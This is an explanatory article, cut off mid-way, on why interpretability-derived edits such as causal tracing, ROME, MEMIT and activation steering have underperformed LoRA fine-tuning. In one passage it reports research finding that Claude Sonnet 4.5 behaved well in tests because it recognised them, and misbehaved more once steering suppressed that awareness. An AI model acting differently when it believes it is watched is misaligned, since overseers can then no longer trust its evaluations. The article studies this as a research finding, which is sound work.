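# Why interpretability-derived edits and interventions have underperformed LoRA and other parameter-efficient fine-tuning

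## What is being compared, and what would count as falling short?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. After training a model, developers often want to change it, for example to correct a fact or to stop it from helping with a crime. They usually do this by fine-tuning, which means collecting examples of the behaviour they want and running gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to bring the model's outputs closer to the examples. Developers can fine-tune a model without knowing what any particular weight does.

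Interpretability researchers study how a model arrives at its outputs and where in the network it represents facts, concepts and skills. Many of them hoped that this knowledge would let people change a model by hand, making precise changes to the relevant part of the network. In most direct comparisons so far, such changes have done worse than LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute and doesn't require users to understand the network's internals.

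### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer breaks text into tokens (words or bits of words) and represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, the list is 12,288 numbers long. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. The running total is the residual stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of practical interpretability, write one layer as two additions, leaving out some normalisation steps:

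x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The attention step consists of several heads working in parallel. For each token, a head scores the relevance of that token and every earlier one, uses those scores to compute a weighted mix of information from them, and adds the result to the stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each token separately. It multiplies the vector by one weight matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the model's neurons. Activations are the vectors the model computes for a particular input, so unlike the weights, they change from one input to the next.

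Every step is an addition, so the final vector is a sum of contributions from all the heads and MLPs. This makes it tempting to look for the one contribution that produced the model's output.

### How LoRA works

Fine-tuning all of a big model's weights takes a great deal of memory and leaves a full-sized copy of the model for every task. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) avoids this by training a small number of parameters and keeping the rest of the model fixed. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed what became its leading method, low-rank adaptation. It replaces a weight matrix W with

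W' = W + γBA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, and γ is a fixed scaling constant. A square matrix of GPT-3's width has about 151 million entries, while B and A at rank 4 have 98,304 in total.

A starts with random entries and B with zeros, so BA is zero and the model at first behaves exactly as before. A batch of examples then goes through the whole model, and the computer calculates a loss, a single number that grows as the model assigns lower probability to the right next tokens. The computer works back from the loss through every layer to find how a small change to each entry of A and B would alter it, then shifts those entries in the direction that lowers the loss, leaving W unchanged. Over many rounds, this finds values for A and B that reduce the loss, without anyone needing a theory about them. End-to-end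 optimisation means choosing an intervention's values in this way, by gradient descent on a loss computed from the model's final output.

After training, users can add γBA into W, so that the altered model runs as fast as the original, and subtract it to recover the original. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. LoRA is a strong baseline despite these savings. Schulman (2025) found in *LoRA Without Regret* that it matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets of the sort developers use after a model's initial training, provided the user applies it to the right layers and doesn't exceed its capacity.

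### Four kinds of intervention

Causal patching means replacing an activation in one run of the model with the activation from another run, to measure its effect on the output. In a standard example, a researcher garbles the words "Space Needle" so that the model no longer answers "Seattle", then restores activations one at a time from an undisturbed run to see which of them brings "Seattle" back. This is a form of localisation, the search for the layers, heads or neurons responsible for a fact or behaviour, and the researcher can go on to edit the weights at the place it picks out. (Model editing is the general term for changing specific facts or behaviours of a trained model while leaving the rest as it was.)

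In circuit scaling, researchers start with a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that they believe carries out a given task. They multiply the outputs or weights of those components by some factor to strengthen the behaviour.

Activation steering changes a model's activations as it runs, without changing its weights. It usually adds a steering vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to the residual stream at some layer. A common way to compute v is difference-in-means, which takes the average activation on examples with a concept and subtracts the average on examples without it.

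A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to predict a property, such as whether a sentence is true. Its weights define a direction in activation space, which researchers can try as a steering vector. Zhang and colleagues warn that high probe accuracy shows only that the information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it.

Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to express activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Training an SAE doesn't require naming concepts in advance.

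Steering differs from LoRA in the form of the intervention (what it can change) and in the estimator (the procedure that chooses the values). Steering changes a single vector at one layer, whereas LoRA makes low-rank updates to weight matrices throughout the model. Difference-in-means computes the steering vector from average activations, without reference to the model's output, whereas LoRA follows the gradient of a loss on that output. When a difference-in-means vector does worse than LoRA, either difference could be the reason. Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) methods help separate the two because they change activations, as steering does, but train the change end to end, as LoRA does.

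### What people hoped for

*Turning off lights with model editing* (Marks, 2023) retells a story from the computer scientist David Bau's talks. Bau's group wanted a picture of a bedroom with its lamps off. Prompting an image generator didn't work, apparently because captions seldom mention unlit lamps. (Marks tried it on DALL-E 2, and one of three images was a borderline success, with the whole room dark.) So the group took a generative adversarial network, an older type of image model, that produced bedrooms. They found a neuron that seemed to control the lamps' brightness, and turning it down switched the lamps off.

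Marks then speculated, in a footnote, about why an edit of this kind might beat fine-tuning. It might need little data, since a researcher could form a good hypothesis about the mechanism from a few examples, or perhaps none. It might also be easier to target. For example, fine-tuning a model to write economics papers that humans rate highly will reward persuasiveness as well as truth. Someone who could tell the two mechanisms apart inside the model could strengthen only the one for truth. Finally, an edit based on a correct hypothesis should have the predicted effect on a broad range of inputs, whereas fine-tuning guarantees the behaviour only on inputs like those in training.

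Marks didn't find the speculation especially compelling, and the lamp example already showed some of the problems. The light reflected off the wall did not change with the lamps, and Bau's group found about 20 neurons in all for the subtler lighting effects. Two lamps in the same picture brightened and dimmed together, and the group could find no neuron that controlled just one of them. Marks knew of nobody who had tried fine-tuning, let alone LoRA, on the lamps, but imagined that it would have worked.

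That hope depends on researchers being able to control a mechanism once they have found it. Three and a half years later, it is still uncertain whether they can. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that researchers can identify a mechanism, confirm by experiment that it matters, and still lack reliable control of the behaviour. One reason they give is the "hydra effect", in which other parts of a network compensate for the altered part.

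### Why simple baselines became the test

An edit can work and still be pointless if a simpler method works better. Partly for this reason, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks and took up problems where it could measure success on a concrete task. The team explained the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025.

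The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs. At first it judged them by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed a model's activations. These measures improved, but it was unclear what the improvement was useful for. The team then tested SAEs on tasks. It had predicted that probes built on SAE features would work better on unfamiliar inputs, but they mostly didn't. Results on unlearning, the removal of knowledge from a model, were similarly poor. SAEs were useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for. But Nanda reported in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that they did worse than "dumb things like steering vectors and linear probes" when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or manipulate.

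The team now recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and inventing something new only if those fail. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, they write that it is very easy to get excited about building something complicated and then "lose to baselines ...". By November 2026, Barez and colleagues had listed this pragmatic approach, which is judged mainly by task performance, as one of six orientations in the field.

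Nanda compares one interpretability tool with others, so none of this is yet evidence about LoRA, though AxBench, a benchmark from earlier in 2025, does include it. The team's favourite success story supports steering. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference in activations between a prompt about being in a test and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted it as the model ran. The rate rose to about 8%. One pair of prompts was enough, and SAEs did no better. Fine-tuning would have needed examples realistic enough not to look like another test, and these are very difficult to construct, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. That argument is about data and doesn't show how a LoRA run would have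 scored.

Some readers rejected the test itself. One commented under the post that requiring research to prove useful within ten years steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. The team admitted that its members disagreed about how much basic science to do. But they also eased the dispute somewhat by requiring baseline comparisons for work that offers a method, while accepting correct predictions as evidence for work that offers understanding. A steering vector recommended for changing models is a method, so it has to be compared with baselines such as LoRA. If it loses, the account of the model behind it may still be right.

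### The yardsticks

A method can win or lose on at least seven counts:

- success on the target: whether the model now gives the new fact, refuses the request or does the task better
- generalisation: whether the change holds for rephrased questions, harder cases and unfamiliar inputs
- side effects: what else changed, from neighbouring facts to the fluency of the writing
- data: how many examples the method needs, and how hard they are to get
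- compute: the cost of finding the change, and of running the model with it afterwards
- number of parameters: how many values someone has to choose and store
- reversibility: whether one can take the change out again

The datasets in *Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (2024) test the first three separately. Each behaviour has a single training example, such as a plain statement of a fact. The tests use more complex inputs, and a separate set checks for edits that generalise too broadly. An editing method could reproduce the training statement perfectly and still fail both kinds of test.

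Steering uses far fewer parameters than LoRA, but parameter count is a poor guide to how well either works. A steering vector for one layer of GPT-3 has 12,288 numbers, while a rank-4 LoRA on two matrices in each of its 96 layers has about 19 million. The two methods are nearly equal in reversibility, since one can subtract the LoRA update γBA about as easily as stop adding the steering vector v.

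Methods that give stronger control tend to need more computing power. Zhang and colleagues rate families of methods in general terms, without testing them against LoRA. Their table rates training a selected part of the weights as giving strong control with few side effects, but needing a lot of computing power. It rates scaling and steering as moderate on both strength and side effects, and needing little computing power. The best choice therefore depends on whether a developer is short of computing power or needs a lasting change.

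The baseline matters too. A steering method that beats prompting, or an editing method that beats full fine-tuning, may still do worse than LoRA. Several well-known results come from comparisons with only prompting or only full fine-tuning.

Doing well on one criterion doesn't show that a method does well on another. The Sonnet 4.5 case favours steering when methods are compared on data, but it provides little evidence about side effects. The DeepMind team says a core difficulty of such work is verifying that the behaviour really came from awareness of the test and that the intervention didn't simply disturb something else.

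Even a single study can use different measures for different methods. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026), which examined how language models handle geometric constraints, tested patching, steering and LoRA. Patching was scored on a probe's predictions, which it repaired. Steering and LoRA were scored on the model's own output, where steering failed to flip answers reliably and LoRA made a substantial improvement. The paper therefore calls the comparison qualitative, and its figures can't be used to rank patching against LoRA.

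## Does finding where a fact is stored show where to edit it?

Several well-known editing methods use causal patching to choose which layer to edit, on the assumption that a fact, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle, is best changed in the layer that stores it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this fact by fact and found almost no connection between where a fact appeared to be stored and where an edit to it worked. Later studies mostly agree about individual facts, although causal patching does seem to find the right general region of the network.

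### Causal tracing, step by step

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed causal tracing, the form of causal patching used in the earlier Space Needle example. The method runs the model three times on one prompt, in this case "The Space Needle is in the city of".

In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual. The researcher saves all the activations and notes the probability of the right answer. When Hase and colleagues traced this prompt, "Seattle" had a probability of 0.923.

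In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens before they enter the first layer. Meng and colleagues used noise with three times the standard deviation of those vectors. The noise leaves the words "is in the city of" intact but removes most of the model's information about which building the sentence describes. The probability of "Seattle" fell to 0.001.

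The restoration run starts with the same noise. At one token and one layer, the researcher overwrites the activation with the one saved from the clean run, then lets the model compute everything after it. If "Seattle" becomes more likely, the restored activation must have carried information about the fact. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that restoring the middle-layer MLP outputs at the last token of "Space Needle" raises the probability to 0.401, while restoring the same layers at "is" raises it only to 0.011. The effect is the restored probability minus the corrupted one:

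last subject token: 0.401 − 0.001 = 0.400

"is": 0.011 − 0.001 = 0.010

The noise had removed 0.922, so restoring the last subject token recovers about 43% of that, and restoring "is" recovers about 1%. Repeating this for every token and layer maps where the information is as the model runs.

Tracing is slightly imprecise about which layer stores a fact, because researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers at once when they trace MLPs or attention. Hase and colleagues, for example, restored five. Researchers do this because a single layer's MLP contributes so little that restoring it alone has hardly any effect, as Park and Jo (2026) explain in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*.

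Meng and colleagues averaged the maps for 1,000 facts in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. MLPs accounted for most of the effect at that token, peaking at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Restoration also had a strong effect in the last layers at the end of the prompt, as expected, because the model is about to produce its answer there.

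"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. The paper then introduced ROME, which edits a fact by rewriting one MLP matrix in those layers. Its successor, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers.

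### Do traces predict which edits work?

Meng and colleagues had compared tracing with editing only on average, but tracing results vary a lot from fact to fact. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, ROME edits layer 6 by default. Hase and colleagues found many facts whose tracing effects peaked far from that layer, in layers 1–3 or 16–20. If a fact has to be edited where it is stored, ROME should work less well on these facts.

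To find out, they took 652 facts that GPT-J already completed correctly from CounterFact, a standard dataset that pairs facts with false replacements. They edited each fact separately at nine different layers. Their main measure of success was the rewrite score, which is how much the edit raised the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible increase. For example, an edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.99 achieves 0.97 of a possible 0.98, for a score of about 99%.

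ROME's rewrite score averaged 99% at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13, so edits tended to score very slightly lower when the tracing effect was larger. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

They then used regression to measure how well the choice of layer alone predicted the variation in rewrite scores, and how much adding the tracing effect improved the prediction. They repeated this for MEMIT and for constrained fine-tuning, which trains the MLP weights of one layer or five while limiting how far each weight can move. They did not test LoRA. They also varied the task, in case tracing was more useful for something other than inserting a false fact.

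| Task and method | Variance explained by layer | By layer and tracing effect |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a false fact, ROME | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Insert a false fact, fine-tuning one layer | 75.6% | 75.8% |
| Erase a fact, fine-tuning one layer | 64.3% | 64.6% |
| Strengthen a fact, fine-tuning one layer | 38.3% | 39.3% |
| Restore a fact despite noise, fine-tuning five layers | 63.4% | 66.6% |

The last row shows the most that tracing added for any combination of task and method. In that task, the model receives the same noised subject as in causal tracing, and the edit has to make it give the right answer anyway. The task has no practical use, but it resembles tracing as closely as an editing task can. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer works better than using the trace to choose a layer.

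ROME succeeds nearly everywhere in the first row of the table, which leaves tracing very little to predict, but this isn't true of the other rows. When Hase and colleagues scored ROME on paraphrased prompts instead, the layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, and tracing added just 2.4 points. In a separate analysis of the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, where localisation should have been most useful, tracing added 0.2 points for ROME.

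Meng and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. If so, an editor doesn't need to find the layer that holds a particular fact.

### What has followed since 2023

Hase and colleagues warned that their results might not hold for models larger than GPT-J or for knowledge other than short English statements. Researchers have since tried newer models and other kinds of data, and choosing a layer for each fact still looks like the weak point.

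Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, used a variant of ROME to edit facts at every layer of three models, the largest being Gemma3-12B. The best single layer for a whole dataset usually did nearly as well as the best layer for each individual fact. The largest gaps they point to between the two were on the WikiBio dataset. With GPT-2 XL, rewrite accuracy on WikiBio was 0.89 for the best layer for each fact, 0.83 for the best single layer and 0.69 for the layer chosen by causal tracing. With Gemma3-12B, the figures were 0.93, 0.85 and 0.68. The first two figures for each model have an advantage because those layers were chosen by their results on the test data, but Datta and colleagues also found that a good single layer for one dataset tends to work on others.

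The layer that causal tracing identifies can also change with the wording of the prompt. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), causal tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16 when the prompt used the wording "is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for "remains the most iconic structure in". These layers are all in the same broad part of the model, but ROME has to edit a single layer, and it isn't clear which of the three it should be.

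Some results support using tracing to choose where to edit. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports better and more specific edits at the layers and word positions with higher average tracing effects. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), editing layers picked by tracing gave a success rate of 95.2%, against 94.8% for the last three layers. The gain was bigger on a finer-grained test of generalisation (75.0% against 70.9%), but the result on a matching test of side effects was worse (17.4% against 19.8%).

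These findings can be reconciled with those of Hase and colleagues, because average effects can identify a good region to edit even if the trace for one fact doesn't show where to edit that fact. Park and Jo found such a region in masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. Both tracing and editing identified early-to-middle MLPs at the last subject token. The best layers for editing didn't exactly match those from tracing, so Park and Jo chose their layers by trying them out. Others still rely on tracing, such as *Moir* (July 2026), an editing method that uses the block of layers with the largest total tracing effect in each model.

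### Sixteen attention heads for truthfulness

All of this concerns facts and MLP layers. Localisation has also been popular for broader behaviours, and here a direct comparison with LoRA exists.

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to make LLaMA-7B more truthful by steering a few of its attention heads. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. For each of the model's 1,024 heads, they trained a linear probe to tell true answers from false ones using that head's output. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy. Li and colleagues selected the heads with the most accurate probes, 48 of them in their main setting, and added a difference-in-means vector to each one's output while the model wrote its answer.

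The main score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, so a model can't score well by always answering "I have no comment." On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the intervention raised the score from 32.5% to 65.1%. Choosing which heads to steer seemed to matter, since steering all heads in LLaMA-7B gave 35.4%, compared with 42.3% for steering only the selected ones.

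In a separate comparison using 5% of the questions, the intervention scored 43.5%, full fine-tuning 36.1%, and putting example answers in the prompt 49.5%. Li and colleagues did not run LoRA. They considered full fine-tuning an upper limit on what parameter-efficient methods could achieve.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, repeated the experiment on Alpaca, comparing 16 heads picked by probing with 16 random sets of 16 heads. With difference-in-means vectors, the heads picked by probing did far better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and steering random heads often had no noticeable effect. Most people would have taken this as good evidence that the 16 heads picked by probing encode truthfulness.

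But the difference-in-means vector comes from the same activations as the probe, so a head with a poor probe may also yield a noisy vector. The test would then measure the quality of the vector more than the importance of the head. To separate the two, Wang and Veitch looked for the best possible edit at each set of heads.

They first trained a rank-1 LoRA on the attention output matrices, using pairs of truthful and untruthful answers and a loss that favours the truthful one. This balanced truthfulness and informativeness almost perfectly, far better than Li and colleagues' method did. They treated the result as an upper bound for the localised edits.

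Next they confined the update to chosen heads. Let o be the combined output of all the heads in a layer, W the matrix that maps it into the residual stream, and r the stream after the layer. The two interventions are then

difference-in-means steering: r' = r + αWθ

trained edit: r' = r + (a · o)Wb

Here b acts as the steering vector θ, and a · o replaces the fixed strength α with one that depends on the input. Gradient descent optimizes a and b. If b is zero everywhere except at certain heads, the edit writes only to those heads.

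Trained edits at the 16 probed heads came close to the LoRA ceiling. In many cases, trained edits at the same random heads that had seemed useless before also came close. Wang and Veitch then edited 24 random heads one at a time, and 5 of these edits matched the ceiling, although none of the 5 heads had an accurate probe. An edit at one head has 4,224 trained parameters, while the LoRA has about 262,000.

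The result undermines the common argument that a component encodes a behaviour if editing the component changes the behaviour as expected. It also shows that most of the probed heads' advantage came from how the vector was chosen.

The experiment doesn't show that location is irrelevant. Nineteen of the 24 single heads fell short of the ceiling, and the probed heads still did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to assign the true answer a higher probability than the false ones. The edits were also less local than they sound, because Wang and Veitch restricted b but not a. When an edit writes through one random head, its strength can still depend on all 32 heads in the layer, including any that track truthfulness. The experiment also covers only one model and one behaviour.

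### Are tracing and editing different questions?

Hase and colleagues interpret their results to mean that tracing shows where activations carry information about a fact during a run, but not where a change to the weights would alter the answer, which is what an editor needs to know. On this view, the traces may still be accurate about the flow of information.

This is plausible because layers only add to the residual stream, and an edit at one layer can add a vector large enough to outweigh what several others contribute. Someone can therefore make the model answer "Paris" without finding and removing "Seattle". Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that some of them happen to do so. They present this as a hypothesis and admit that it would be surprising, because later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones.

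If the interpretation is right, edits should succeed in places that carry little information about the target, and they do, both in GPT-J's layers and in Wang and Veitch's random heads. Tracing should also become more useful as the editing task becomes more like tracing. It did, but the improvement was only about three percentage points, which suggests that the mismatch between the tasks is not the whole explanation.

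Tracing didn't help with erasing facts either, even though erasing a fact should be different from overriding it, since a fact that stays in the weights might come back. This may be because tracing doesn't find the weights that store a fact, or because Hase and colleagues' measure, the probability of the old answer, doesn't show whether the fact is gone.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for the second reason using facts whose location they knew. They trained personal details of invented people into randomly chosen weights of two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and then applied existing methods for removing knowledge. They scored each method by how well its changes picked out the right weights, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, yet it suppressed the addresses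 almost as well as an "oracle" that was given the right weights and trained only those.

The difference appeared when Boglioni and colleagues briefly trained the models on other personal details and asked again for the erased ones. The oracle's models leaked fewer of the erased email addresses than any other method's. For phone numbers and driver's licences, the best existing method held up equally well. LoRA wasn't one of the removal methods, and facts that a model learns in ordinary training may be spread more widely than these planted ones. Still, it seems that knowing a fact's true location can help to remove it for good, but current methods don't find that location.

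### Looking for the location after the edit

Researchers may have been tracing the wrong model, because causal tracing examines a model before the edit, when it still gives the old answer. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) argue in *The Anatomy of an Edit* for examining models after editing and comparing successful edits with failed ones.

They edited facts in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B with ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning of a single layer, and examples in the prompt. For each method they kept about 50 successes and 50 failures. They then estimated the contribution of each attention or MLP step to an answer y:

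contribution = log p(y | h + c) − log p(y | h)

Here h is the residual stream before the step, c is what the step adds, and p is the probability the model would give y if it produced its output directly from that point. Subtracting the unedited model's contribution shows what the edit changed.

The pattern was similar for all four methods. In successful edits, attention in the middle and late layers contributed most to promoting the new answer, while attention and MLPs together suppressed the old one. ROME changes only an MLP at layer 17 of GPT-2 XL, so the weights it edits are in a different place from the components that then contribute most to promoting the new answer.

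Cao and colleagues used this to design MEGA, a steering method that shifts the residual stream just after attention across a range of middle and late layers. A detector switches it on only for prompts about the edited fact. On 120 CounterFact edits in GPT-2 XL, MEGA averaged 0.96 over five measures, compared with 0.93 for SAKE, an earlier method that steers only the last layer, and 0.62 for ROME. ROME scored lower mostly because of two tests in which the prompt casts doubt on the new fact. On the edited statement itself, ROME scored 1.00 and MEGA 0.99.

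The attribution was only a rough guide to where to steer. Avoiding the early layers was right, since steering layers 0–25 gave an average of only 0.60. But layers 15–40, 22–47 and 31–47 all gave 0.96, so the choice among these ranges made no difference to the average. Popular is a harder dataset that tests whether the model also updates facts that follow from the edited one. On it, MEGA's reported average on GPT-2 XL was 0.50, the same as SAKE's, while steering the ordinary residual stream, which the analysis had not favoured, reached 0.56. On LLaMA2-7B, ROME beat MEGA by 0.50 to 0.42.

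Post-edit attribution therefore has some practical value, at least for ruling out bad locations, but using it to choose where to edit requires successful edits to analyse first. The results also don't show that it closes the gap with LoRA, because the only fine-tuning Cao and colleagues tested was of a single MLP layer, which on GPT-2 XL was the first.

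## Do editors built on localisation change facts better than fine-tuning?

ROME, MEMIT and the later AlphaEdit all edit the MLPs that causal tracing pointed to, though tracing may not pick the best layer for each fact. Early studies found that these editors changed facts better than fine-tuning did, mainly because fine-tuning damaged unrelated facts. For long series of edits, however, researchers had trained their fine-tuning baselines in an unusual way, and fine-tuning with ordinary training has since done better than the editors on most measures. Direct comparisons with LoRA are rarer, and their results are mixed.

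### How ROME rewrites a fact

Meng and colleagues treat the second weight matrix of an MLP, W, as a store of keys and values. The key k is the vector of neuron activations at the last token of a subject such as "Space Needle". The value v = Wk is what the MLP then adds to the residual stream. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME makes the matrix return a new value v* for the Space Needle's key k*, while changing the values for other keys as little as possible. This problem has an exact solution:

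W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

C describes which keys are common, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia text. Multiplying W' by k* gives exactly v*. The output for any other key k also moves, by this fraction of the full change:

k*ᵀC⁻¹k / k*ᵀC⁻¹k*

If the fraction were 0.1 for the Eiffel Tower, a tenth of the Space Needle's change would leak into the Eiffel Tower's value.

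ROME finds k* by averaging the key over short random texts that end in the subject, so that the edit doesn't depend on the words before the subject. It then finds v* by gradient descent, keeping all the weights fixed and adjusting the MLP's output at the last subject token until the model predicts "Paris". A second term in the loss penalises changes to the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a tower.

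ROME therefore still relies on gradient descent, which it uses to optimise one vector against the model's final output. It then uses algebra to write that vector into the weights. Only the location (a middle MLP, at the last subject token) and the form (a key and its value) come from interpretability. The edit has the same form as a rank-1 LoRA update to a single matrix, with Λ as B and (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ as A. LoRA learns both A and B from the loss, whereas ROME calculates A from the key.

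### From one fact to thousands

MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, inserts many facts at once, using layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. For each fact, gradient descent finds the residual-stream vector that would produce the new answer at the last of these layers. Each layer then contributes a share of the change. With the new keys as the columns of K₁, and the gaps between the desired and current values as the columns of R, the update to one layer is

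Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ represents the keys already in use, and a larger C₀ preserves old facts better but makes new ones less accurate. ROME reproduces its one new value exactly, while MEMIT allows a small error on each fact so that it can fit thousands.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to remove this trade-off. They multiply the update by a projection matrix P that keeps only the directions that existing keys don't use. If K₀ contains the keys of the facts to preserve, then ΔPK₀ = 0, and so

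(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

The layer then gives the same output as before for every key in K₀, however large the edit. In practice, the protection is approximate, because Fang and colleagues estimate K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and treat a direction as unused if its eigenvalue is below 0.01.

### The early case against fine-tuning

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact by making one edit at a time. They counted an edit as successful if the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. They also checked "neighbours", similar subjects for which the old answer is correct and should stay more probable. These are the results for GPT-J:

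| Method | Success | Success on paraphrases | Neighbours still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Fine-tuning one layer, with limits on weight changes | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model the new fact but also changed what it said about similar subjects. Limiting the weight changes reduced this damage, but the edit then often failed on paraphrases. Only ROME did well on both. For example, after fine-tuning on the false statement that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that another physicist, Robert Millikan, studied "the physical and biological aspects of the human mind". After the same edit with ROME, it described Millikan as an astronomer, which is wrong but matches what it wrote before the edit.

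Fifteen volunteers compared ROME's text with text from the limited form of fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times more likely to find ROME's text more consistent with the new fact, but they tended to find it less fluent.

MEMIT extended this advantage to editing many facts at once. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, it had a success rate of 98.9% and kept 73.7% of neighbouring facts correct. Fine-tuning had a success rate of 99.4% but kept only 46.9% of neighbouring facts correct, and the fine-tuned model could no longer write coherent text. The MEMIT paper ended with the question of whether interpretability-based methods might become a common alternative to "traditional opaque fine-tuning approaches".

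Fang and colleagues then made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in sequence. AlphaEdit had a success rate of 98.9% on CounterFact, compared with 83.3% for fine-tuning, 65.7% for MEMIT and 64.4% for ROME. Fine-tuning beat the two older editors on this measure, though it kept fewer neighbouring facts correct. None of these three papers included LoRA as a baseline in its main comparisons.

### What happens when the model writes its own answer

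Many editing studies score answers by "teacher forcing". If the new answer is "Horacio Coppola", the test gives the model the question and checks the first token it predicts. The test then supplies the correct first token, whatever the model chose, and checks the second. It stops at the length of the correct answer, so any errors the model would have made after that don't affect the score.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, scored edited models more realistically by letting them write freely and having another language model judge the answers. They used three existing datasets and models to build a test of 19,249 questions, and made each edit to a fresh copy of the model. Success rates averaged about 96% under the usual scoring, but six methods on Llama-2-7B averaged 38.5% under the realistic scoring.

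That average understates how well ROME and MEMIT did, because it was pulled down by two methods that keep edits in a separate memory, which scored 1.2% and 21.6%. On Llama-3-8B, ROME fell from 98.7% to 69.1%, MEMIT from 96.7% to 64.9%, and single-layer fine-tuning from 100% to 56.0%. ROME still beat fine-tuning on that model, but was slightly behind on Llama-2 (58.5% against 61.1%). Yang and colleagues did not test LoRA.

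Long sequences of edits were much harder, with an average success rate of about 10% after 1,000 edits to the same model. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, a 2024 study of GPT-J, had found that a model's answers about neighbouring facts get steadily worse as ROME and MEMIT edits accumulate, and that ROME forgets almost three times as many of its earlier edits as MEMIT. *ALOE* (2026) tested editors on sequences of up to 1,301 edits. ROME and MEMIT lost nearly all their CounterFact edits on two Llama models. The edits survived on Qwen3-8B, but ROME left at most 20% of unrelated answers intact.

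AlphaEdit holds up for more edits, but not indefinitely. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, closely reproduced its success rates after 2,000 edits. After 5,000, Llama-3-8B scored 49.0% for success, 49.7% on paraphrases and 49.5% on neighbours, about what a model would score by ranking the old and new answers at random. GPT-J also fell to 48.3%, then climbed back to 97.8% after 10,000 edits, and Suresh and Hariharan couldn't tell whether this was a real recovery or a fault in the evaluation.

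Suresh and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, possibly because these models arrange their MLPs differently. Edited models often wrote incoherent text even when their probability scores were excellent, and the researchers could not rule out a bug in the published code as the cause.

### Repairing the fine-tuning baseline

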